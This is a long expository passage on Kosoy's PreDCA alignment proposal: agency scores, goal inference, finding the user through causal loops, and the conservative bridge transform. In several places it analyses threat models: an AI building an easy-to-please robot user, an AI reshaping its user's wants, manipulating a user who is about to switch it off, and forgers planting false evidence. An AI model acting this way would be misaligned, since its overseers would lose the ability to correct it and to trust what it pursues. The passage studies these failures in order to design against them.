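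ADAM could instead use the probability that a random policy does as well, as in the 2022 version, in place of the shortest competing policy. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two measures always agree up to a constant. They might not, because a large set of policies can be likely as a whole even if each member takes many bits to describe. For example, a thousand coin tosses always produce some record, though nearly every such record takes many bits to describe. She also conjectures that chance can't create much agency, meaning that if a short program builds policies out of coin tosses, their average score should be at most about the length of that program.

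A reader of the article raised the more serious objection that programs that explicitly search for the best action are short. A program that searches for the best policy for *U* with a computing budget of *n* steps has a length of roughly K(*U*, *M*) + K(*n*) plus a constant, and K(*n*) can be small even if *n* is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. If more computation leads to better policies, the program with such a large *n* will do at least as well as any real agent. After subtracting K(*U*, *M*), the agent's score is at most the length of a search routine plus a few bits for the budget, so a brilliant person could hardly score higher than a dull one. The 2022 score with a simplicity prior has the same problem.

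Kosoy agreed and said this was why she expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to penalise running time as well as length, so that a vast search could no longer compete just because its program is short. Her preferred method relies on a new kind of prior, which she was still trying to construct when she reviewed the agenda's progress about a year later.

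### Whether the inferred goal is unique

To study the inference of goals separately, Kosoy assumes that the agent's prior ζ is known. The measure then becomes

g<sub>0</sub>(π) = sup<sub>*U*</sub> [ min { K(π′) : E<sub>ζ,π′</sub>[*U*] ≥ E<sub>ζ,π</sub>[*U*] } − K(*U*) ]

The candidates for the agent's utility function are those that reach the supremum or come close to it. If the prior is also unknown, the agent's behaviour isn't enough to fully separate the prior from the utility function. For example, a man who always carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may hate getting wet. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility, which is all that matters for the agent's decisions.

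Even with a known prior, two quite different goals might be about equally good candidates. Kosoy doesn't expect a unique answer for weak agents, and remarks that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. She hoped for one in the limit of very high scores, and proposed a conjecture about the ideal case. Suppose the same policy is AIXI's optimal policy for two computable utility functions, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>. The conjecture was that the two must be locally equivalent. This means that around any infinite history there is a neighbourhood, consisting of histories with a long enough opening in common, in which

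*U*<sub>1</sub> = α*U*<sub>2</sub> + β, with α > 0

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes a decision, so no method could rule out such differences. A reader asked whether the conjecture should also allow other transformations that preserve the order of outcomes, such as squaring. Kosoy answered that it shouldn't, because these transformations change the expected value of gambles. If an agent values three outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 1, it prefers the middle one to an even chance of the other two. After squaring, the middle outcome is worth 0.36 and the agent prefers the gamble.

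The same reader then asked about changing the utility of situations the agent never reaches. If a bizarre Go position were worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would presumably stay the same. Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture as she had stated it. *U*<sub>2</sub> could be the same as *U*<sub>1</sub> except that it assigns 0, the lowest possible value, to everything after some action the optimal policy doesn't take. The policy is still optimal, but the two functions differ completely on what would follow that action.

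One repair is to let utility depend only on observations. Another reader also found a counterexample to this version. It uses two goals that depend only on *k*, the number of times a certain signal appears before the first interruption, such as the utility functions 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup> and 1 − 3<sup>−*k*</sup>. If the agent is at least 75% sure that the signal appears whenever it presses a button, its best policy for either goal is to keep pressing. But no choice of α and β turns one function into the other near the history in which the signal never stops.

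This policy is extremely simple, so its g<sub>0</sub> is low, and Kosoy wanted uniqueness only for policies with very high scores. The conjecture could therefore be restricted to policies with infinite g<sub>0</sub>. The reader suspected that it would still fail but had no counterexample, and Kosoy's article now includes a note that other versions might be true. The complexity penalty doesn't help when g<sub>0</sub> is infinite, because subtracting any finite K(*U*) from infinity leaves infinity. For real agents, whose scores are finite, the penalty would count against a goal with an arbitrary exception.

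A weaker conjecture could compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce. That might be enough to describe the agent, but it probably isn't enough for PreDCA, because an AI that is supposed to do better than its user will reach outcomes that the user's own policy would not.

### The argument that simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of data about behaviour can reveal what a person wants, even with a simplicity prior. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a "planner" that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they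 assume that the AI already knows π perfectly.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. So π alone gives no information about *R*.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

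- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward for doing what π prescribes;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty for doing what π prescribes.

This is because applying the simplest compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a few short operations turn π into any of the absurd pairs. So in any reasonable programming language, these pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest one. A fourth case may be more worrying. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π, then so is the pair with both reversed, which describes someone who wants the exact opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it. Reversing both takes only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their negation.

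Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is informal. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify exactly how much of each price was due to bias. An online critic replied that this kind of argument proves too much, because one could also use it against Occam's razor in physics. The law "these events happen" is likewise only slightly longer than the simplest combination of laws and initial conditions, and real physics is complicated too. Perhaps the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour does involve their real goals. This is a fair reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed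 pair, which is about as simple as the reasonable pair whether or not the conjecture is true.

Kosoy cites the paper in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* and uses g<sub>0</sub> to argue the opposite. Her measure rejects all the problem cases. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well, including the shortest one, so the score is about zero or less. A reward for following π takes about as many bits to describe as π does, so its score is no better. If the reward penalises following π, the person does as badly as possible, so the shortest policy is again at least as good. The reversed pair fails for much the same reason as "avoid coins" did in the ten rooms. Someone who is good at getting what they want is bad at getting the opposite, and some very simple policy will usually do at least as well.

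This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner and consider only the total length of the pair. Kosoy restricts the planner by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because nobody can derive it from observations alone. Their paper ends by calling for a minimal set of such assumptions, for which Kosoy's measure is a candidate.

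The assumption can lead the AI to mistake a person's errors for their values. ADAM can attribute a person's failures to false beliefs, and a version that penalises running time could also account for limited computing power. But if a systematic error has neither cause and is simple to describe, the AI will be inclined to treat it as something the person wants. How much this matters depends on what human irrationality is like.

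### Thoughts as part of a policy

The policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a rule for outward behaviour. Two chess players who would make the same move in every position have the same policy, even if one calculates each move and the other has memorised a table of moves. It seems strange that their values should depend only on the moves.

In a 2022 note, Kosoy considers whether agency and values are purely behavioural. Her cartesian measure appears to be, because it depends only on the policy. The physicalist score also depends on the agent's source code, but she thinks this may be a minor difference, since the code mainly serves to locate the agent in the universe. She still denies that the theory is purely behavioural, because it gives the agent access to a computer. Some of the agent's actions tell the computer to run a program, and some of its observations are the results.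 A policy therefore covers what the agent chooses to compute as well as what it does in the outside world, so the player who calculates moves and the player who looks them up have different policies. Kosoy suggests that the policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts".

Specifying an agent in this way requires its source code and a rule for which actions run which programs and how the results come back. Kosoy thinks the score may need a penalty for complex rules, presumably because almost anything could be interpreted as having rich thoughts under a sufficiently contrived rule. There is also a physical test, which requires the universe to have realised any calculation that the agent's history includes running. She considers this necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because the universe might realise the calculation elsewhere, with no causal connection to what the agent observes.

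Including thoughts gives the AI more evidence. If someone works out that an option is worse and then takes it anyway, their reasoning and choice together are better evidence of a mistake than the choice alone. The theorems still apply, though, because they hold for any policy, including one that covers thoughts. The AI would still need to assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

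It is also unclear how to apply this to a brain, which has no obvious line between the agent and the computer it uses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy speculates that a suitable version of ADAM would treat some of a person's inner life as internal inputs and outputs of this kind, but she writes that she doesn't know how the solution would work for humans in practice.

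## How the user is picked out from all other agents

Once the AI can tell which programs are agents, it still has to find the user among them. A hypothesis that describes the Earth contains billions of people, many animals, other AIs and perhaps aliens, and the AI could in principle adopt the goals of any of them. PreDCA narrows the list by looking at how agents are causally related to the AI. The 2022 version starts from the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, and the 2023 version starts from the agent in closest contact with the AI when the AI starts up.

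### Agents that could have prevented the AI

Under a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of the AI if there is some policy σ that H could have followed so that the AI's code would not run. The engineer who pressed the start button is a precursor because she could have left it alone. Soto also counts the engineer's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded the Earth long ago. A precursor need not have meant to create the AI, or even have known about it.

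A cartesian agent couldn't use this test because, as Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, it treats its own existence as an axiom. A physicalist AI can ask what would have kept its code from running. (The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so "does not run" has to mean that the transform no longer shows the program running.)

The test stops the AI from making its own user. An AI that maximises its user's utility function would do best with a user who is very easy to please. If it served the nearest agent, it could build a robot that only wants a lamp to stay lit, put the robot at the terminal, and leave the lamp on. The robot would fail the test because it arrives after the AI and could not have prevented the AI from existing.

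Kosoy points out a more general obstacle to this trick. When the AI looks for agents, it leaves its own policy unspecified, so the hypothesis covers the policies under which it builds the robot and those under which it doesn't. Because the robot's program runs under only some of these policies, the transform doesn't show it running, and the AI never checks whether the robot is a precursor. The same reasoning would exclude an agent that somebody built before the AI started, if they built it only because they predicted that the AI would reward them.

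### When a hypothesis leaves no alternative

Suppose that, under Θ, an engineer called Ada is certain to create the AI. The AI then can't coherently suppose that she declines, because no possibility in Θ is compatible with that. The only weighting left gives zero to every possibility, and Kosoy and Appel don't count that as a belief. The definition could therefore fail to identify Ada as a precursor, even though she is the most obvious one.

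Kosoy considered several reasons why this might not matter. Hypotheses that settle Ada's decision may take so many bits to describe that they carry little weight. A hypothesis could also leave her decision completely open, but under the worst-case rule, the worst case may then be that Ada never creates the AI, and no policy can score higher than that case allows. The hypothesis would give the AI no reason to prefer a very good policy to a harmless one, so it would have almost no influence on what the AI does, even if it were true.

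The precursor test can work if Ada's decision depends on how the AI would behave. People usually build a machine because of what they expect it to do. If Ada creates the AI only when she predicts that it will be helpful, her decision is open because the AI's policy is open, and the AI can secure its own existence by having a helpful policy. This is like Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which someone has put money in a box only if they predicted that you would leave a second box alone. Infra-Bayesian theory can handle such problems, but the test works only if Ada's predictions really do depend on the AI's policy. They may not, since engineers are often surprised by what they build.

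Kosoy also proposed changing the test to use coarsenings of Θ, which are hypotheses that allow everything Θ allows and possibly more. For example, one coarsening agrees with Θ about everything except Ada's decision, which it leaves open. The AI would take all the coarsenings of Θ in its simplicity prior, including Θ itself, and suppose in all of them at once that Ada follows σ. It would then rescale what remains into a proper belief again. Kosoy tentatively calls the result a soft counterfactual, and the original kind a hard one.

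Suppose Θ takes 20 bits to describe and the version that leaves Ada's decision open takes 22. Their prior weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so if these were the only two hypotheses, their shares would be 0.8 and 0.2. Now suppose that Ada declines. Θ doesn't allow this, so it is ruled out, and dividing the remaining 0.2 by itself gives the other hypothesis a share of 1. In that hypothesis, the AI's code doesn't run if Ada declines, so Ada is a precursor.

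Unlike this simplified example, the full prior also includes the hypothesis that anything at all may happen. This hypothesis is a coarsening of every other one, and it has a large weight because it takes very few bits to describe. Under it, nothing shows the AI's code running, whatever Ada does. The test would presumably have to compare the results of Ada's different policies, because otherwise any agent might pass it. Kosoy listed "major conceptual holes in the definition of precursors" among her main concerns about the 2022 version. She thought only further mathematics, especially on how several agents interact within IBP, could settle the matter.

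### Sorting the precursors

Even with a sound definition, most precursors are not the user. In the 2022 version, the AI sorts them into three classes:

| Class | Who should be in it | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Humans | Acts on an aggregate of their utility functions |
| Irrelevant | Animals, earlier AIs and other non-human agents that really belong to the AI's past | Ignores them |
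| Malign | Agents behind a simulation meant to mislead the AI | Discards the whole hypothesis |

To distinguish the user from other agents, the AI would use each agent's intelligence score and estimated computing power. Kosoy also suggested using a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and expected that the designers would know a good deal about other AIs. The classifier only needs to recognise at least one malign agent in most of the malign simulation hypotheses, weighted by prior probability.

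Mistaking a human for an irrelevant agent would leave one person out of the aggregate, but mistaking the cat for a malign agent would be much worse, because the AI would discard a true hypothesis and act on whatever false ones were left. Soto's aliens, who could have prevented the AI, are an especially awkward case. Under Kosoy's outline, the AI discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, so if such aliens really exist, it would discard the truth. Her description of the classifier puts them in the irrelevant class instead. But a civilisation that could have conquered the Earth might look a lot like one that could simulate it, at least in intelligence and computing power.

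Kosoy admitted she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it needed knowledge from outside computer science. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. The model would have to be very precise, since a hostile simulator could resemble a human in any respect the model left out. It could also describe only the computational side of human thought. To use facts about the physical brain, the designers would have to tell the AI how to recognise a brain in its own physics, which is the kind of translation IBP is meant to avoid.

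Kosoy replied that she no longer believed a model of human cognition was necessary. By then she had a different way of identifying the user, which requires much less knowledge about humans.

### Finding the agent closest to the AI

The precursors of an AI include nearly everyone whose actions led to the present, and Kosoy remarks that the 2022 version might serve every human who ever lived and perhaps some hominids. She proposed picking out the actual user by measuring how closely each agent interacts with the AI.

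The measurement uses mutual information, which is the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The AI supposes that it takes a random action at some point in its history, and calculates how much an agent's later observations would reveal about that action. For example, if the AI displays one of 16 symbols at random, someone who reads the screen gets all 4 bits. Someone in the corridor who hears only a beep for 8 of the symbols and silence for the rest gets 1 bit, and someone in another city gets none.

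The action has to be random for the same reason that doctors assign treatments at random in a trial. If a fire alarm goes off, the AI may print a warning while a person down the street looks up, and their behaviour will be correlated even though neither influenced the other. A symbol chosen at random shares no earlier cause with what the person sees, so any correlation must come from the AI's influence.

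The AI can repeat this calculation for different agents and times to work out everything its first actions could affect. Kosoy calls this a future causal cone, by analogy with the light cones of relativity, which contain the events a signal could reach. The AI can also work out everything that could have affected its observations by some later time *t*, which is a past causal cone. An agent lies where the two cones overlap if the AI's first actions affect that agent and the agent's response reaches the AI by time *t*.

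The user should be the precursor that enters the overlap at the smallest *t*. An astronaut on the Moon needs at least 2.6 seconds or so to complete the loop, because light takes that long to go there and back. Somebody sitting in front of the AI can do it in less than a second.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a setting designed to make this work. The AI wakes up in a room with the user, who can see every character it prints on a terminal, while a camera lets the AI watch the user. During the AI's early history, no other agent has such a short and tight loop with it. The table shows how some other candidates drop out:

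| Agent | Could have prevented the AI | The AI's first outputs affect it | Its response soon reaches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the terminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her late grandmother | Yes | No | No |
| Operator at the local power station | Yes | Not for a long time | No |
| Robot that the AI builds later | No | Yes | Not until the AI has built it |

The grandmother and the operator may both have greatly influenced what the AI sees, but neither qualifies as the user, because the loop has to begin with the AI.

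The two directions of the loop aren't equally easy to measure. The user sees everything the AI prints, so the mutual information from the AI to the user is close to its maximum. In the other direction, a camera and a keyboard pick up only a small part of the activity in the user's nervous system. Kosoy therefore suggested fixing *t* at a value where only the user should be in the overlap, and choosing the agent with the most mutual information.

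A rule that chooses the closest agent will always choose somebody, even in a hypothesis where the real user is missing. It also lets a slightly closer agent take the user's place. In her reply to Soto, Kosoy described a different rule, under which every agent within a fixed threshold of closeness counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. A simulator then can't pass as the user just by being closer to the AI than the human is, because the human would still be within the threshold and the AI would discard the hypothesis.

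### A second agent in the room

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that, under this rule, the designers must make sure there are no other agents in the room and must set the right threshold for how high a program has to score to count as an agent. Otherwise, Kosoy writes, they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter on himself and is merged with an insect that got into the machine.

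Mutual information doesn't depend on understanding. A cat that watches the screen may receive the characters almost as fully as a person who can read them, and the camera records its movements too. If the cat scores high enough to count as an agent, the true hypothesis has two users, so the AI discards it. Only false hypotheses remain, in which there is no cat or the cat is not an agent. If the designers raise the threshold to exclude the cat, they have to be sure that they haven't also excluded the person. A second AI on the same network would be harder to exclude this way, because it could score higher than the person and respond much faster.

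The AI might also count the person more than once. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises the question of whether a human agent's boundary lies at the light on the retina and the contractions of the muscles, at the surface of the brain, or at the surface of the cortex. Each boundary gives a different program, with different inputs and outputs, and all these programs are in close contact with the AI. If the AI counted them as separate agents, it would find several users in every hypothesis that contained a human, and would discard all those hypotheses. It needs a way to recognise the programs as descriptions of one person. Kosoy hopes that a mature version of her agency measure will settle where the boundary goes.

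### Applying the bridge transform twice

Random actions and mutual information are one way to define influence between agents. Kosoy also sketched a definition that uses only the bridge transform. Let Q be the set of programs whose causes the AI wants to find, such as all the programs that make up one agent's behaviour, and let Δ be the set of all ways to assign outputs to the programs in Q. The calculation has three steps:

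1. Apply the bridge transform to Θ. The result is a belief about triples (γ, α, *x*), where α records which outputs the physical facts leave open.
2. Forget the physical world *x*, and keep only the part of α that concerns the programs in Q. This gives a belief about pairs (γ, δ), where δ is a subset of Δ.
3. Apply the bridge transform again, with δ in the place of the physical world.

Step 1 finds the programs whose outputs affect physics. Step 3 is meant to find the programs whose outputs affect whether the programs in Q run and what they return.

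Suppose Q is the AI's code, and a computer runs it if Ada's decision program returns "yes" but not if it returns "no". The physical facts determine what Q outputs only if Q runs. Whether they determine it therefore depends on Ada's decision, so her program should appear among the causes. The definition also covers messages, because in IBP, running Q on the input "hello" and running it on "goodbye" are different computations, and Ada chooses which one runs by choosing what to type.

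If Q includes every program, the second transform returns all the programs that are running, which is a sensible result. For smaller sets, the definition is only a sketch. There are two natural ways to carry out step 2, and Kosoy was not sure which is correct. Step 3 also might not detect Ada's influence, because even when Ada says no, the first transform still leaves it possible that the AI's code runs. If the same facts about the AI are possible whichever way Ada decides, they are not evidence that her decision matters.

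### The user before the AI's influence

The tight loop between the user and the AI exists only after the AI starts, but PreDCA takes the user's values from before that. In the 2023 version, the AI uses the same notion of causality to find the point in the user's life at which it begins to influence them, and it adopts only the goals the user had up to that point. The reason given in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that this leaves the AI with no perverse incentive to modify the user.

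Suppose an AI is supposed to serve whatever its user wants at the time, and the user wants to cure a difficult disease. The AI might find it easier to change what the user wants, for instance by persuading them to take up gardening instead. Under PreDCA this wouldn't make the AI's goal any easier, because the goal depends on what the user wanted when they sat down at the terminal. The AI might still have other reasons to manipulate the user, for example if the user were about to switch it off.

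The rule should also help with the robot at the terminal, even though the 2023 version has no separate precursor step. A robot that the AI built has no history from before the AI's influence, so there is nothing to infer its goals from.

An AI may begin to influence people before anyone switches it on. Causality in IBP holds between computations, so if Ada worked out in advance what the AI would say and changed her mind as a result, the AI's program would already have influenced her. A strict version of the rule might then have to go back to before she made the prediction. Her colleagues' vague expectations about AI presumably wouldn't count as influence, but the definition would need a threshold for what does.

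The AI is restricted to the user's past, but the user's program as it was before the AI started also determines what they would have done in situations they never faced. Most people, for example, have never had to choose between saving a stranger and saving a painting, let alone decide what should happen to the world after a superintelligent AI arrives. The AI doesn't need to put the user in such situations to find out what they would have done.

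Each hypothesis gives the AI its own answer, which may be wrong. Two hypotheses can agree about everything Ada has done but disagree about whether she would save the painting. The AI then has to learn which is right from other evidence, such as how human brains work or what Ada does later. It can use later evidence because the rule restricts whose goals the AI serves, not when it may learn about them.

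Many programs also have the same outputs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the AI needs a way to choose among them, probably by preferring a short description. The choice could matter for goals that depend on the user's own program, such as the user's happiness.

### Erased and faked evidence

A reader of Soto's explanation objected that the AI can't look at the past directly. It has to reconstruct what the user did from present evidence, such as a photograph or the furniture in a house that the user once chose. Somebody could destroy this evidence or plant false evidence, and so change the values the AI infers.

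The AI would have no obvious reason to burn photographs, because it judges its policy under each hypothesis by the goals of that hypothesis's user, and burning them doesn't change what that user wanted. The danger comes from other people, such as a rival who wants the AI to believe that its user always shared the rival's ambitions.

Soto replied that this is a special case of feeding the AI misleading inputs, and that a sufficiently capable AI would see through it. The AI builds a model of the whole physical world, including its history, and then looks at what the user did in that history, rather than searching for traces of one person. Destroying records and planting forgeries are physical events that leave their own traces, so the forger would have to make the false past fit everything else the AI can observe.

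The reader agreed that traces would remain but asked whether there would be enough, and whether anybody could prove a bound. Blowing up many things at once might destroy more than the AI could recover. Another reader thought that someone with a large digital footprint would leave enough behind, since the AI needs a good understanding of their preferences, not a perfect copy of their life. If the user is still alive, their brain is also a rich record of who they were, although it may have changed since.

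Soto answered that if the AI couldn't reconstruct the past even moderately well, it would probably be bad at understanding the world in general, and people could easily turn it off. On this view, failing to learn about the past is a lack of capability, and it would be a strange coincidence if that failure distorted only the AI's goal.

This answer is reasonable when the AI is not very clever, but much weaker when the information no longer exists. An AI could be excellent at physics, engineering and predicting what people will do next, and still have no way to recover the contents of a burnt diary. Soto partly conceded this, saying it might be worth considering whether physical limits on reconstructing the past could make PreDCA slightly more dangerous for extremely capable systems.

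Erasing evidence and faking it would probably have different effects. If the evidence is erased, several hypotheses about the user's values remain plausible, and the AI has to choose a policy that accounts for all of them. Successfully faked evidence would make the AI confident in one wrong hypothesis, and it would then pursue the wrong goal without hedging.

### More than one user

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". Extending the method to groups would take more than adding up several people's goals, because the rule that discards any hypothesis with more than one user would discard every hypothesis in which two colleagues start the AI together. The designers would have to tell the AI how many users to expect, or find some other way to distinguish a colleague from an intruder.

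Kosoy suggests in a footnote that a special method for groups might not be needed, because an AI that serves one person might itself arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected the creation of this AI or a similar one. This would be superrational cooperation, in which people cooperate because they expect others who reason as they do to reach the same decision. Ada might want her AI to take her colleagues' wishes into account, because if one of them had been at the terminal instead, she would have wanted that AI to take hers into account. Under this idea, which Kosoy calls speculative, the weight given to the colleagues' wishes would depend on how the AI and its one official user reason about cooperation.

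## Whether human values have the form the method needs

The AI will nearly always find some utility function over computations that fits its user best, even if the user's real values have a different form.

### Whether people have utility functions

Suppose Ada can have £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days. Today she would rather wait for the larger sum, but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the £100. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. One simple formula for it divides each sum by 1 + *d*/4, where *d* is the delay in days. By this formula, the two sums are worth 11.8 and 12.6 to her today, and 100 and 88 on day 30. Her ranking of the same two outcomes has reversed, so a single utility function can't describe both choices unless one of them was a mistake.

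Behavioural economists have described many patterns of irrational behaviour, and people often tell Kosoy that humans therefore have no utility function, or are not agents at all. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls this reasoning confused. She suspects that much of the research doesn't replicate, though she cites nothing for this. Her better argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and act differently once they learn about it, unless the mistake is too small to be worth correcting. She therefore attributes irrationality to limited information or computing power, to errors that vanish in the limit the theory studies, or to noise that isn't part of the person's thinking, rather than to what people fundamentally want.

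PreDCA can make some use of this, because Ada's program also determines what she would do if someone explained hyperbolic discounting to her. If she would then lock the money away until day 31, the goal of getting the larger sum explains more of her policy than it first seemed to.

Some theorems derive expected utility from a few assumptions about consistent choice, but Kosoy treats them only as evidence for it. She gives more weight to the large body of theory that relies on expected utility, such as game theory and control theory. She thinks a useful objection would offer a better alternative or a very concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

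She also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have values, since words like "good" and "safe" make little sense otherwise. She compares values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can sensibly talk about even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a good reply to somebody who wants aligned AI but denies that people have values. It doesn't show that those values form a utility function over computations, or that an AI could recover them accurately enough. A few doubtful particles barely move the sun's centre of mass, but a small error in a utility function could matter a great deal once a powerful AI maximises it.

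A person might also consist of several agents, or have preferences that change over time, as Ada's do. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need an extension for such cases. She starts with the simplest model, in which each person is one agent, and would abandon it only when it is well understood and clearly inadequate. She adds that the extension may be unnecessary, because a person's component agents or successive selves might behave as one agent through superrational cooperation. Each day's Ada would realise that the others reason as she does, and they would all choose to wait. But Ada didn't wait, and the AI has to infer her values from the program she actually is, while superrational cooperation may describe what she would do if she reasoned better.

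Soto's objection is harder to answer. He worries that PreDCA would rely on extremely messy patterns of behaviour instead of a small, well-understood core of values. Human biases might be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable theory couldn't separate what nearly everyone values from the quirks of one civilisation, and he thinks acting on those quirks could have awful consequences.

Kosoy's reply covers the biases that people give up when they learn about them. It applies less well to a prejudice that someone learned as a child and would defend if challenged. The AI would probably interpret such a prejudice as a value, as it would other systematic errors that are simple to describe. One could answer that the prejudice is one of this user's values, and that an AI that removed it would be serving somebody else. Or perhaps the user would give it up after years of careful thought.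 The user's program determines whether they would, but it also determines what a skilled propagandist could persuade them to believe. The inference rule weights possible histories by their probability, and gives no extra weight to those in which the user thinks carefully.

### Why the AI couldn't want a program not to run

Even if people have utility functions, the original version of IBP can't represent a very common kind of value, which is wanting something not to happen. Suppose Ada wants nobody to run a detailed simulation of a person in agony. She would also like somebody to enjoy a cup of tea, but she cares about that far less. With invented numbers, her losses might be as follows:

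| Which programs run | Loss as Ada means it | Loss the AI acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 110 |
| Tea only | 9 | 109 |
| Agony only | 110 | 110 |
| Both | 109 | 109 |

Because the original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, the AI has to consider cases where more programs are running than each row lists, and under the worst-case rule it uses the highest loss among those cases. Every policy therefore includes the loss of 100 for agony, whether or not the AI runs the simulation, so that loss can't affect any decision. If simulating the agony were the only way to get somebody a cup of tea, the AI would do it, because a loss of 109 is lower than a loss of 110.

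In symbols, the AI behaves as if its loss function were

*L*<sub>max</sub>(γ, α) = max<sub>α′</sub> *L*(γ, α′)

where α′ ranges over the subsets of α that contain γ. A smaller set leaves fewer outputs open, so it corresponds to more running programs. Kosoy and Appel proved that replacing *L* with *L*<sub>max</sub> makes no difference to the expected loss under the beliefs that their transform produces. They therefore decided that the theory might as well require loss functions that never increase when more programs run, and they call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

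If PreDCA used the physicalist intelligence score to infer Ada's goal, the trouble would start before the AI acted. The goals "prevent agony and provide tea" and "provide tea" differ only by a constant 100 in the losses the AI acts on. The same policies therefore do at least as well as Ada's for either goal, and both goals have the same g. The second goal is shorter, so the AI would conclude that Ada doesn't mind the agony. If she gave up her tea to prevent it, the AI would conclude that she was bad at getting tea.

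Kosoy told Filan that the transform works this way because any description of physics might be a coarse version of a finer one that contains more programs. Even a description in terms of quantum fields could leave out something smaller that encodes a lot of suffering people. Filan suggested that such an agent couldn't like one person's happy life and dislike another's miserable one, and Kosoy agreed that it can't regard a program as bad and want it not to run.

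The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and creating a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. Most people can imagine fates worse than death, and in 2022 Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to IBP.

She had listed several possible explanations. The theory might be wrong or incomplete, or people might be confused when they think that hell is worse than death. Another possibility is that the universe can run only a limited number of computations, so an AI that values happy ones has a reason not to run miserable ones in their place. This helps if agony and tea merely compete for the same computers, but not if simulating the agony is the way to get the tea that uses the least computation.

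### The conservative bridge transform

When Kosoy and Appel published IBP, they mentioned that keeping only the maximal elements of the bridge transform would be an easy way to avoid monotonicity. They expected this to interfere with learning, because a more precise hypothesis could then lead to less precise conclusions. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Marcus Ogren develops this idea with mathematics that Kosoy devised. Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and its replacement the conservative bridge transform.

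To find the maximal elements, one compares weightings by how much they leave open. A weighting ranks at least as high as another if it can match all of the other's weight with weight on the same γ and the same physical world, and with sets α that are at least as large. The conservative transform then has four steps:

1. Apply the original transform and keep only the weightings that no other weighting outranks. These leave as much open as the hypothesis allows, so they treat a program as running only where the physical facts require it.
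2. Add every weighting that results from swapping outputs in these, deleting any weight whose new γ falls outside α.
3. Add all mixtures of the weightings so far, along with their limits.
4. Add every lighter version of the result.

The last three steps restore the properties that the theory requires of a belief about which programs are running, without bringing back the weightings in which every program runs regardless of the physical facts.

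In the earlier example of a lamp that depends on a program's output, the original transform gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the program is realised, and the AI can't rule out that the probability is 1. The maximal weightings all put 0.7 on the program being realised and 0.3 on its being unrealised, so under the conservative transform the upper probability is also 0.7. If running the program carries a loss of 100, the worst-case expected loss is 100 under the original transform and 70 under the conservative one. If the AI disconnects the lamp, so that it lights with the same probability whatever the program returns, this loss drops to 0 under the conservative transform but stays at 100 under the original, so only the conservative transform gives the AI a reason to disconnect it.

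Ogren calls a belief about γ and α a computationalist hypothesis if the actual outputs are among those α leaves open, and if the belief includes confidence in a program's output only when it also includes that the program is running. For finite sets, Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces such a hypothesis, and that applying it again changes nothing. The transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which a particular program isn't running. This removes the monotonicity principle, so Ada's wish to prevent the agony can affect what the AI does.

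The conservative transform has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected, which is that a more precise hypothesis can overturn a confident conclusion. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes and a single possible physical world. If the AI knows nothing about which computational universe is actual, the transform leads it to conclude with confidence that physics has no connection to computations. If it adopts the more precise hypothesis that the first universe is actual, it concludes that the physical facts determine which universe is actual. An AI using the conservative transform might miss a real simulation because its description of physics is too coarse, whereas with the original transform it had to suspect that simulations of agony might be running everywhere.

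The theory also lacks an account of learning, which Ogren describes as the biggest remaining hole. The first task is to define what it would mean for a physicalist agent to learn well. An AI that is very reluctant to simulate suffering may find it harder to learn, and Ogren suggests that it might have to ignore suffering in simulations it runs on one trusted computer. Nobody has shown that the conservative transform is the only one with the properties a bridge transform should have.

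### Whether the user is a physicalist

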